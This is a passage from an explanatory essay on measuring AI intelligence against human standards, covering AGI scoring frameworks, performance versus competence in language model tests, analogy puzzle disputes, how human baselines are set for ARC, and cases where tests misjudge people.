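| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

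Each ability has its own subdivisions. Within on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4%, deduction and theory of mind 2% each, and planning and adaptation 1% each. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to game, though two graders may well disagree.

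Both models are now old, and the profile is more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have something like amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile.

The totals depend heavily on the weights. GPT-5 would score 74% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally. It would score 43% if working memory, memory storage and speed counted for 20% each instead. But no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well on every one of the ten abilities.

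This definition answers part of the criticism. It sets out what counts before any scoring begins, and it makes its weights explicit, whereas the extra weight MMLU gives to law is accidental and unstated. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their weights as one reasonable choice among many.

The definition is still anchored in humans, but through the concept itself rather than the choice of questions. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ from one another. It includes speed because some people are quicker than others at simple tasks, and speed earns a machine as many points as reasoning does. The same method tends to overlook what people have in common, because an item that everyone passes has no variation to analyse, just like the 18 statements that always got the same answer from GPT-4. An ability that every healthy adult has could be essential to intelligence and still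 barely appear in the theory.

There is also no evidence yet that the ten abilities are separate in machines, or that the adapted tasks measure them there. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls these open questions that the theory's long record with people can't settle. It also distinguishes the theory, which was not designed to judge AI, from later choices about how to adapt the tests, weight them and set the pass mark.

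Defining intelligence by human abilities is appropriate if the question is whether a system can do what a well-educated adult can do, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their definition is about human-level AI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison that can't serve as a theoretical definition, but even if that is right, the comparison can still be useful. It would be a mistake, however, to treat GPT-5's score of 57% as the amount of intelligence it has, because intelligence could take forms other than the human profile.

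### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Google DeepMind published a similar scheme in March 2026, with a firmer plan for comparing AI with people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance and not covering the full breadth of human cognition.

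Their own list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of these, bring the total to ten.

Testers would first give a system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party would audit the tasks and results. The testers would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school, and calculate what share of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. They wouldn't combine these results into a single total, so they wouldn't need to weight the ten faculties, but they would still have to combine the tasks within each one.

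Burnell and colleagues take human cognition as their reference point, but they acknowledge that it is possible, "even likely", that some aspects of it don't matter for artificial systems. They also expect such systems to have cognitive processes that people lack. Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier proposed, with Marcus Hutter, a definition of intelligence that doesn't start from people.

Burnell and colleagues also try to specify what a system achieves, not how. Human memory research distinguishes short-term from long-term memory, for example, but these are mechanisms of the brain, so the framework measures only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Text is an awkward case, because a language model receives it directly while people have to see, hear or touch it. They decided that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it from a page.

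The framework has not produced any scores yet. Its designers found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a Google competition on the data-science site Kaggle to help fill them. Even a full set of tests would not answer some of the criticism. A percentile shows how a system ranks against people on certain tasks, but those tasks may not isolate "attention" in a machine, and Burnell and colleagues list construct validity among their sources of uncertainty. They also say researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects a system's work in the real world.

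### Measuring before defining

Critics may be wrong to expect a definition before measurement. Scientists often measure something long before they can define it, as they did with temperature. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), citing the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes temperature as a construct that had to be "invented". People were using thermometers in the seventeenth century, about two hundred years before physicists had a satisfactory theory of what they measured. Without those early measurements, scientists might never have found a definition.

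Sühr and colleagues recount an example from psychology. In 1974, researchers proposed that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory. At first, nobody could say whether the two were distinct. Decades of experiments established that they are distinct but connected, and the theory changed during that time.

The reply is a good one, but making thermometers trustworthy took a great deal of work. The earliest instruments had open tubes, so their readings changed with air pressure as well as heat. Makers solved this by sealing the tube, and they agreed on fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water, so that instruments from different workshops would give comparable numbers. Even then, an alcohol thermometer and a mercury thermometer that agree at both points differ by several degrees halfway between them. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault looked for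 the kind of thermometer whose readings agreed best when he varied its construction, and he favoured gas.

Some features of a scale are harmless conventions. *Chiral Measurements* (2021) points out that zero falls at a different temperature in Celsius, Fahrenheit and Kelvin, and that a measurement is good if it helps people achieve practical goals. By that standard, the equal weights in the AGI Score are not a problem in themselves, and the score should be judged by whether it helps anyone predict something.

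Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they measure what they are meant to measure. Open-tube thermometers respond to air pressure as well as heat, so they would have risen and fallen together when the weather changed, and their owners might have taken this as proof that they were all measuring heat. The single factor behind ten AI benchmarks could similarly reflect compute rather than intelligence. AI researchers can alter a model's training data or instructions and see whether its scores change as their theory predicts, which psychologists can't do with people.

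In at least some fields, existing benchmarks meet the weaker requirement of ranking models consistently. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. Such a benchmark can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Sühr and colleagues accept using benchmarks to rank models, but add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which is a reason not to include people in the same ranking.

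A thermometer can put a person and a stone on one scale because equal readings have the same consequence whatever the objects are made of: no heat flows between them when they touch. In a test of intelligence for people and machines, equal scores would also need to have the same consequence for both. Researchers could check this by giving people and models with the same score new tasks on which the test is supposed to predict performance, and seeing whether they do equally well. If the models did consistently worse, researchers would know that the score did not mean the same thing in both groups, even without a definition of intelligence.

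## Failure without inability, success by unfamiliar means

A model may score worse than people on a test because it lacks the ability or for some other reason. Linguists and psychologists separate these possibilities by distinguishing performance from competence, as the linguist Noam Chomsky did in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student who cheats in an exam performs well without being competent, while one who knows the subject but panics performs badly despite being competent.

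Psychologists who study people look out for both failures that don't reflect inability and successes achieved by unfamiliar means. In their March 2026 paper in *Computational Linguistics*, Millière and Rathkopf complain that language model researchers almost always ask whether a success was genuine, but hardly ever whether a failure was. They suspect that these researchers want to avoid anthropomorphic bias, which is a reasonable aim but doesn't justify the opposite bias.

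### A lead that depended on the layout

High scores need checking. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked people and GPT-4 to work out the pattern in grids of digits and fill in the one missing entry. When the gap was in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 got 81% right and people got 72%. When it was in a random position, GPT-4 got 48% and people got 77%. The patterns were of the same kind, so GPT-4's lead had depended partly on the layout.

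The lower score needs as much scrutiny as the higher one. Language models learn to predict what comes next, so a gap in the middle may cause difficulty unrelated to finding the pattern. Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 could correctly identify the gap's location in all nine positions of a simple grid, but a model can locate a gap and still have trouble filling it out of order.

### Asking a model about grammar

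Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always means it lacks the ability. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a capable model fail: extra task demands, too little computation while the model answers, and interference between its internal mechanisms.

The idea of task demands comes from research on children. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word. A test that required them to speak would miss what they know.

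Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 openly available models. One experiment used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The researchers tested each model in two ways. They asked it which sentence was more grammatical, with 1 or 2 as the answer, and they calculated the probability it assigned to each sentence, counting the result as correct if the grammatical one was more probable. Guessing would score 50% on either test. They asked each question with the sentences in both orders, so a model that always answered 1 would score exactly 50%.

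The models generally did better on grammar when they were not asked an explicit question. Models from two of the five families scored barely above chance on the explicit question, so a researcher who relied on it might have concluded that they could not tell good grammar from bad. But the question also requires a model to interpret the instruction, compare two numbered sentences and report the result, and none of these is part of that ability.

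Hu and Frank had predicted that such demands would affect weaker models more, as they do younger children. The gap between the two methods shrank as models grew larger. This effect was statistically significant for predicting words and solving analogies, only just significant for grammar, and not significant for trick questions such as "A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much does the coat cost?" (The answer is $1.50, not $3.) The models had not had the later training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions, so this obstacle probably matters much less for the assistants people use now.

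### Nested sentences

Unequal preparation can also distort a comparison with people. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four versions of GPT-2 on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The inner verb, "holds", has to agree with "man", and the outer verb, "are", with "keys". The researchers checked whether the model gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one.

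The models almost never got the inner verb wrong without the words "near the cabinet". With three such words added, they did worse than chance in one condition, where a singular noun stood between two plural ones. Given "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they usually preferred "hold" to "holds". People also found the inner verb harder in the group's earlier study, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), but they stayed above chance.

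The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen noticed in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, he put a few examples into the models' prompts to make up for this. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced.

The examples may have taught the models something new rather than just shown them what to do. But the same could be true of the people's training, and *Language Models as Models of Language* suggests that people may also need practice before they do well on the hardest sentences. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) offers some evidence from inside small open models, where examples seem to strengthen an existing mechanism. That work concerns abstract patterns and letter puzzles, so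 it doesn't settle the question for grammar.

### Too little computation, and interference

A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer at once, it can't solve many problems that require a long series of steps. Writing out its reasoning first lets it do more computation, which is why reasoning models such as o1 can fail a problem when they can write only a little reasoning and solve it when they can write more.

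The same thing can happen without any written reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats an internal calculation as many times as the researchers choose. In one problem, someone puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more repetitions, with nothing else changed, it favoured "glow sticks".

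This makes "ideal conditions" an awkward part of the definition of competence. If they include unlimited computation, a program that tries every series of moves is competent at chess, and one that tries every string of symbols is competent at finding proofs. Few people would accept that. Anyone who claims that a model has an ability should therefore state how much computation the model needs to use it.

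A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language interfere. Millière and Rathkopf give an example of interference in neural networks, citing work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda's network memorised the sums in its training data and also developed a general method of adding. For a while, the memorised answers interfered with the general method, so the network did badly on new sums. Its accuracy on them rose once further training had removed the memorised answers.

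This is good evidence that interference can happen, but it comes from small networks trained on a single task. It is much harder to show that interference explains a particular failure in a large language model.

### The shuffled alphabet

The longest dispute over auxiliary factors concerns letter puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter devised for studying analogies. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of its analogy tasks, including puzzles like this one.

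Lewis and Mitchell suspected that the models relied on familiarity with the ordinary alphabet. They shuffled up to 20 of its letters, or replaced it with a list of symbols, and showed the new order with each puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45%. People's scores hardly changed as the alphabets became stranger, while the models' scores fell. On the most complicated puzzles, both people and models did badly, with people scoring 26% and GPT-4 scoring 20%.

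Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed language models' failures on analogy problems with a reordered alphabet to difficulty with counting. Their alphabet began x y l k w b f z t n and ended p d i c s e. If b f z t changes to b f z n, then p d i c should change to p d i s, because the last letter is replaced by the next one in the alphabet. They argued that solving this requires working out the letters' positions in the list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. They therefore tried a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

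GPT-4 alone got 22% of the puzzles right. With code, which it used to find the letters' positions, it did about as well as people. When the researchers told the code-writing version not to use code, its score fell to 22.5%. The preprint by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) also reports that GPT-4 got nine out of ten puzzles wrong when the solver had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter, and that it used code to measure the distance between letters only in the one it got right.

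Lewis and Mitchell reply that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter, only which letter comes next. In a separate check on shuffled letters, GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. They add that code helped less on puzzles that involved sorting or repairing a sequence. The preprint's figures support this. GPT-4 with code failed all 20 repair puzzles, although 16 of its wrong answers followed another valid rule.

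Millière and Rathkopf lean towards the counting explanation. They say people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but can easily look back at the alphabet. I think the experiment shows that GPT-4 could find the rule in many of these puzzles, because it wrote the code itself and used it only for positions. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could reason within a strange alphabet, because the code turned the letters into numbers, which are as familiar as the ordinary alphabet. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what the puzzles are supposed to measure.

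### Children and newer models

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) tested 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models from 2024 on simple letter puzzles. Each puzzle appeared in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

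| Group or model | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

In the Latin alphabet, all but one of the models did about as well as the children or better, but with symbols all of them did worse than the children. The researchers then asked the models which symbols came just before and after a given one. Claude 3.5 did about equally well on this task in all three alphabets, so errors in following the order of the symbols can't alone explain its lower scores on the symbol puzzles. All four models were worse at naming the symbol two places away, but only one of the five puzzles in each alphabet required that.

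However, Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, which is enough to state a solution but not to work one out in writing. The children had no such limit on their thinking. Some of the failures that a lack of knowledge doesn't explain could therefore be due to a lack of computation.

These experiments are also weak evidence about current models. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason, and the newest models in either study date from 2024. Leading models now reason at length before they answer, and many can run code. GPT-6 Astra has learned unfamiliar games without instructions, so it could probably handle a shuffled alphabet, though this is an untested guess. Small models have improved as well. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that two small open models largely solve ordinary next-letter puzzles after seeing two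 examples, but have more trouble when a letter has to move back one place.

### Fair comparisons between species

Animal researchers have long faced similar problems. In the mirror test, they put a mark on an animal's body and watch whether it uses its reflection to find and remove the mark. An animal that ignores the mark may not recognise itself, or it may recognise itself and not care about the mark. Researchers aim for "species-fair" comparisons, in which obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested are about equally serious for each species.

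Fairness in this sense often requires different procedures for different groups. Stevenson and colleagues read the instructions aloud to the children, who were still learning to read. They showed people the Greek letters but gave the models the letters' names, such as "alpha", because the models could list the alphabet in that form. They also tried five ways of wording the puzzles for the models and reported the results from the best one.

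The ten-token limit is harder to defend on these grounds, because people faced no comparable limit. Lampinen made a similar complaint about the nested sentences, though in that case the people had received extra help. Equal obstacles don't guarantee measurement invariance, but without them a difference in scores is very hard to interpret.

### When an excuse can be tested

Someone who claims that a model has an ability could use auxiliary factors to excuse any failure, but then no result could count against the claim, and it would be worthless. If help with counting doesn't raise the score, they can blame the wording of the question, then the token limit, then some interference that nobody has found yet.

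Millière and Rathkopf count something as an extra task demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Answering questions about grammar, for example, is separate from having a sense of grammar, since children can recognise well-formed sentences long before they can explain the rules. Experiments can check whether a demand lowers performance, but whether it is separate depends on how one defines the ability. Hu and Frank admit that their notion of a task demand is informal.

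An excuse for a model's failure is testable if it names an obstacle and predicts what will happen when researchers remove it. If counting is the problem, help with counting should raise the score and unrelated help should not. Webb and colleagues' experiment met this standard, because GPT-4 with the code-writing setup but no code did no better than GPT-4 alone. The help must also leave the model to do the part of the task being tested. Telling it the rule would raise its score too, but would not show whether it could find the rule.

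A good excuse also lets us predict something beyond the failure it explains. Hu and Frank predicted that the gap between their two methods would be wider in smaller models, and they could have been wrong. Someone who blames Claude 3.5's poor results on the ten-token limit should expect it to do much better without the limit. If it doesn't, the excuse is wrong. After a few excuses have failed this way, the most likely explanation is that the model can't do the task.

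An employer who needs a model to work tomorrow with the company's existing software can judge it by its performance. Someone assessing what a model might do when other people use it has more reason to worry about hidden competence, because a simple change can remove an obstacle. For example, a different harness let GPT-6 Astra keep its reasoning on ARC-AGI-3.

### Solutions that people would not use

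Millière and Rathkopf call the other form of anthropocentric bias "mechanistic chauvinism". It is the assumption that if a model solves a problem differently from people, its solution can't be general, however well the model performs.

They give the example of two programs that add numbers. One has memorised an enormous table of sums, while the other has learned a general method that differs from the one people use. Neither adds as people do, but only the first lacks competence, because it can't answer a sum that isn't in its table.

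Testing a program on new sums can usually show whether it has memorised answers or uses a general method. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, so a program could have memorised all their sums. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, far too many for any computer to store, so a program that reliably adds random twenty-digit numbers must have a general method. Mistakes also help distinguish the two. A program with an incomplete table fails wherever an entry is missing, whether the sum is easy or hard, while one with a faulty method tends to fail in a pattern, such as whenever there is a digit to carry.

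This doesn't work when a task has few possible cases. On a clock face with twelve numbers there are only 144 sums, so a program could store every answer in a table. Researchers have to keep some sums out of the training data or look inside the program. Nanda and colleagues did both, and found that their network turns numbers into rotations around a circle and combines them. Schools don't teach addition this way, but the method works for sums the network never saw in training.

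Examining a network's internals can also mislead, because researchers sometimes find a mechanism that looks meaningful but contributes little to what the network does. A good check is to disable the mechanism and see whether the network's answers change.

An unfamiliar method is still a reason to test a model more widely, but dismissing the method without that testing is biased. People who can find a pattern in a grid can usually find it wherever the gap is, while GPT-4's results showed that this isn't always true of models.

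Lewis and Mitchell come close to this when they object that counting letters "violates the spirit" of the puzzles. But Hofstadter and Mitchell designed the puzzles to avoid arithmetic so that they would test general mechanisms of analogy. Lewis and Mitchell's objection is fair if they mean that GPT-4 with code was doing a different task, but it would be chauvinism to say that a system which reliably finds the right rule can't be reasoning by analogy because people don't use code.

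### Is there any other yardstick?

Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities should guide research without setting conditions that every system must meet. They are answering the objection that human cognition is the only suitable standard, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from what humans have written. They agree that research presumably has to start with human cognition. But a researcher can look for something like human memory in a model without insisting that it work the same way.

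They add that experiments must be able to settle whether a model has an ability. If memory is defined as something neurons do, no silicon computer can have it, and there is nothing to investigate. They therefore want researchers to describe abilities by the procedure a system follows, not by what it is made of. Ying and colleagues draw on a similar distinction by the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A machine can resemble a person in one of these respects and not in the others.

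A description that leaves out the physical parts and covers only the procedure can still be too narrow. If addition means working from the right-hand column and carrying digits, Nanda's network can't add. Millière and Rathkopf propose to keep revising the descriptions as researchers learn more about how models work. They expect that this could eventually produce a list of abilities that is quite unlike the human one and better explains where machines succeed and fail. They don't yet give an example of an ability on that list.

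## Which people count as the human standard

Anyone who compares a machine with people has to decide which people to use. Researchers call the human result the human baseline and often report it as a single number. In *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Chapin Lenthall-Cleary and Cole Gaboriault complain that a single number leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

Suppose the average person scores 50 on a test and a model scores 60. If people's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the model beats about 98% of them. If the standard deviation is 25 points, it beats only about 66%. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault want testers to publish the whole spread of human scores. Where that is impractical, they ask for results from at least two groups at different levels, such as mathematics undergraduates and postdocs.

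### Four meanings of "human performance"

"Human performance" can mean the result of an average person, an expert, the best person, or a panel whose members each solved some of the tasks. Here is an invented panel of three people and three puzzles:

| | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Solved | Solved | Failed | 67% |
| Ben | Failed | Solved | Solved | 67% |
| Chloe | Solved | Failed | Solved | 67% |
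| Solved by at least two people | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

A machine that solves two of the puzzles matches both the average and the best person on the panel. It still scores below the panel's collective 100%, which no single member achieved.

An expert baseline depends on who counts as an expert. In the comments under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because models learn from judges' written decisions, which leave out some of the real reasons. A model could therefore meet a baseline set by law students but not one set by judges.

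### The ARC panels

ARC-AGI-2, the second set of grid puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, has a panel baseline of this kind. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people without training and reported that humans could solve 100% of them. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault point out that this means at least two people solved each puzzle within two tries. The average participant solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted, and the foundation's website also gives a figure of 60%.

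Even the average is hard to interpret. Participants had a fixed time, earned money for each right answer and lost nothing for wrong ones, so they had a reason to skip puzzles that looked hard. A puzzle counted as attempted if someone viewed it for more than five seconds. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault conclude that the fair average lies between 0 and 66%.

That range is too pessimistic at the bottom and not secure at the top. People who left a puzzle within five seconds did not count as failing it, which raises the average. But people who left after ten seconds did count as failing, which lowers it, and some of them might have solved the puzzle if they had stayed. (Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault are also promoting a test of their own, in which players work out the physical laws of a fictional universe.)

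The foundation changed its procedure for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, with a limit of 30 minutes per game. They received $115 to $140 for taking part and $5 for each game they finished. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, an attempt now counted only if it included more than 30 actions, so giving up sooner was not recorded as a failure.

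The foundation recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people on 414 candidate games. Each game got about seven attempts on average, although ten people were supposed to try it. Participants averaged about six recorded attempts each, although they got through roughly nine games in a session. Both gaps may be due to plays that were too short to count and some sessions that the foundation threw out.

Those sessions came from people who rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones. The foundation thinks they misunderstood the incentives, but dropping a hard game for an easy one is a sensible way to earn $5 payments in limited time. Excluding these sessions is reasonable if the aim is to learn what people can do when they try, but it makes the remaining results a worse guide to how a random visitor would do.

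The foundation kept a game if at least two of its ten testers finished it. A game that only one person in five can finish would pass this test about 62% of the time, and one that only one person in ten can finish would pass about 26% of the time. Six or more people finished many of the games, so most are probably not that hard, but the rule alone doesn't guarantee that a typical person could finish them.

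The rule fits the foundation's definition of AGI, which requires a system to acquire any skill that a human can. Two untrained people finishing a game is enough to show that humans can learn it. It is weaker evidence that the games are "easy for humans", as the foundation also describes them, because most readers will take that to mean easy for most people.

To set the scoring baseline, the foundation ranks the people who finished a level by how few actions they took and uses the middle one. If two are in the middle, it uses the one who took more actions. The foundation says this gives a strong but representative result that one exceptional player can't distort. However, the ranking leaves out everyone who failed, as METR's human completion times do. If four of ten players finish a level, the baseline is the third-best of the ten, so a system that matches it has done better than most people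 who tried.

The people on these panels worked separately. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger (2026), both at the University of Western Australia, describe human intelligence as social, embodied and collective. They think that any comparison with separate individuals leaves out something essential. A research group or a company might therefore be a better baseline for some purposes, but the machine should then presumably be allowed to work with others too.

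### A standard that most people fail

The second criticism of human-centred testing is that some definitions of AGI exclude most humans. Lenthall-Cleary's *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* criticises the requirement that an AGI be able to do anything a human can do. Because "a human" includes Einstein, this sets a standard above ordinary human ability. No one is world-class at everything, so perhaps no person who has ever lived would meet it.

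A long list of requirements excludes many people even if each requirement is easy. If 90% of people meet each of ten independent requirements, only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, meet all ten. Human abilities are not independent, though, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and this raises the figure. The table shows the share of people who would meet all ten requirements, assuming that each ability follows a bell curve:

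| Share of people who meet each requirement | Unrelated abilities | Correlation of 0.5 between abilities | Perfectly correlated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.2% | 10% |

The middle row is the most surprising, because with a moderate correlation between abilities, only one person in eleven is at least average at all ten. The bottom row describes people in the top tenth at everything. If the abilities were unrelated, we would expect only about one such person in the world.

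Lenthall-Cleary proposes three less demanding terms. "Baby AGI" solves new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average, and he thinks it already exists. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as a typical person but may lack, for example, long-term memory. "Strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer. He would call a system that matches the best humans at everything a superintelligence.

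His standard for strong AGI may also exclude most people. If it requires reaching the average at every task, most people fail (middle row of the table). If it requires only what nearly everyone can do, a large minority still fail (top row). One commenter suggests comparing a system with the median person after a month of training, because most people don't know the rules of chess but could learn them. Lenthall-Cleary agrees this is sensible, provided the system can have the same training.

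Another commenter reverses the title, saying that a definition of AGI is bad if it *includes* most humans. He argues that the achievements that matter come from abilities most people don't have, and that the term has long referred to something powerful enough to be dangerous. He says people who have read for years that AGI might kill everyone will assume that a system called AGI has that power. Lenthall-Cleary answers that the best-known warnings, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, are about superintelligence, not AGI.

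The disagreement is largely about a label, since both sides can agree that a system has passed one threshold and not the other. But the label can mislead. Someone who hears that "human-level AI" is decades away may conclude that no machine will match an ordinary office worker before then, when the forecaster meant a machine that matches the best physicist and the best novelist. A government worried about AI that can design weapons has good reason to use a demanding threshold, but no reason to call it human-level.

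### When a test misjudges people

Definitions can also exclude people through the tests that go with them. Some people fail a test even though they have the ability it is meant to measure, as language models sometimes do.

Psychologists often measure children's intelligence with the Wechsler scales, a varied set of tasks, several of which require spoken answers. Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the missing piece of a pattern, depends much less on language. In 2007 Michelle Dawson and her colleagues reported in *Psychological Science* that 38 autistic children scored, on average, 30 percentile points higher on Raven's than on the Wechsler scales. Some scored more than 70 points higher. Non-autistic children showed no such gap.

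The size of the effect is uncertain. When Sven Bölte and his colleagues repeated the comparison in 2009, they found a much smaller gap, and only in autistic people with Wechsler IQs below 85. The higher score is also not necessarily the right one, since Raven's covers a narrower range of abilities. But even the smaller gap means the choice of test affects how intelligent some autistic people appear to be. A researcher who relies only on the Wechsler result may mistake difficulty with language for low intelligence.

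False-belief tests ask a child where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. In a 1985 experiment, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith found that 16 of 20 autistic children gave the wrong answer, while most of the other children were right. Many psychologists went on to make the stronger claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind.

Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau reviewed the evidence in 2019 and found little support for the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. Some of the original findings had failed to replicate. People's scores on different theory-of-mind tests were often only weakly related, and predicted empathy and everyday social behaviour poorly. The false-belief questions use difficult grammar, and non-autistic children with language impairments often fail them too. Four of the autistic children in the 1985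 experiment passed, so its result never applied to all autistic people.

These tests are now popular for language models. If the scores measure a person's understanding of others so poorly, they probably don't measure a model's well either.

Schooling and culture affect results too. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told villagers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. Some villagers who had never been to school answered that they had not been there and couldn't say. Luria thought that schooling changed how people reason. The American psychologist Sylvia Scribner later studied unschooled villagers in Liberia and found that they usually got such problems right when they reasoned from the stated facts. Most of their mistakes came from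 relying on what they already knew instead of using only the stated facts, as schools teach people to do.

The materials used in a test can matter as much as its rules. In 1979 Robert Serpell asked English and Zambian children to copy patterns. The English children did better with pencil and paper, while the Zambian children did better with wire, which many of them used to make toys. The two groups did about equally well with clay. A tester who had used only paper would have concluded that the English children were better at seeing patterns.

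ARC's designers try to avoid this by using only core knowledge, but they have not entirely succeeded. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault found an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle whose key, along the edge of the grid, has to be read from left to right. Someone who reads Arabic, or who has never used a map with a key, might find this less obvious. Participants at the San Francisco testing centre had various jobs, but a panel from one American city can't show that people everywhere have the same core knowledge.

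### People who lack an ability

Some people lack an ability that many definitions of intelligence require. The best-known example is Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting memories of new events after a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. His surgeon, William Scoville, and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation. He scored 67 on a separate memory scale, where the average is 100.

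The AGI Score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed gives 10% of its points to long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Molaison would have lost most of those points, so he could not have reached 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly reply that they set out to describe a healthy, well-educated adult, not the minimum a person needs to be intelligent. But then a score below 100% doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence.

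People with severe aphasia have lost much of their ability to use language, usually because of a stroke. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and her colleagues described three men who had great difficulty with grammar but could still do arithmetic. They could solve problems with brackets, which determine the order of the steps much as grammar determines who did what to whom in a sentence. In an earlier study, Varley and Michael Siegal found that a man with severe aphasia could reason about causes and about other people's beliefs. These men could reason in ways that a written or spoken exam would not have shown.

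### What a counterexample proves

Each of these cases can serve as a counterexample to a definition. The argument has the same form whatever the ability C is:

1. This person is generally intelligent.
2. This person lacks C.
3. Therefore C is not necessary for general intelligence.

The argument is valid, because if C were necessary, nobody could be intelligent without it. David Duffy makes a similar point about language models in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He compares the models to people with neurological conditions, including Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe memory loss, and says such deficits don't mean someone lacks general intelligence.

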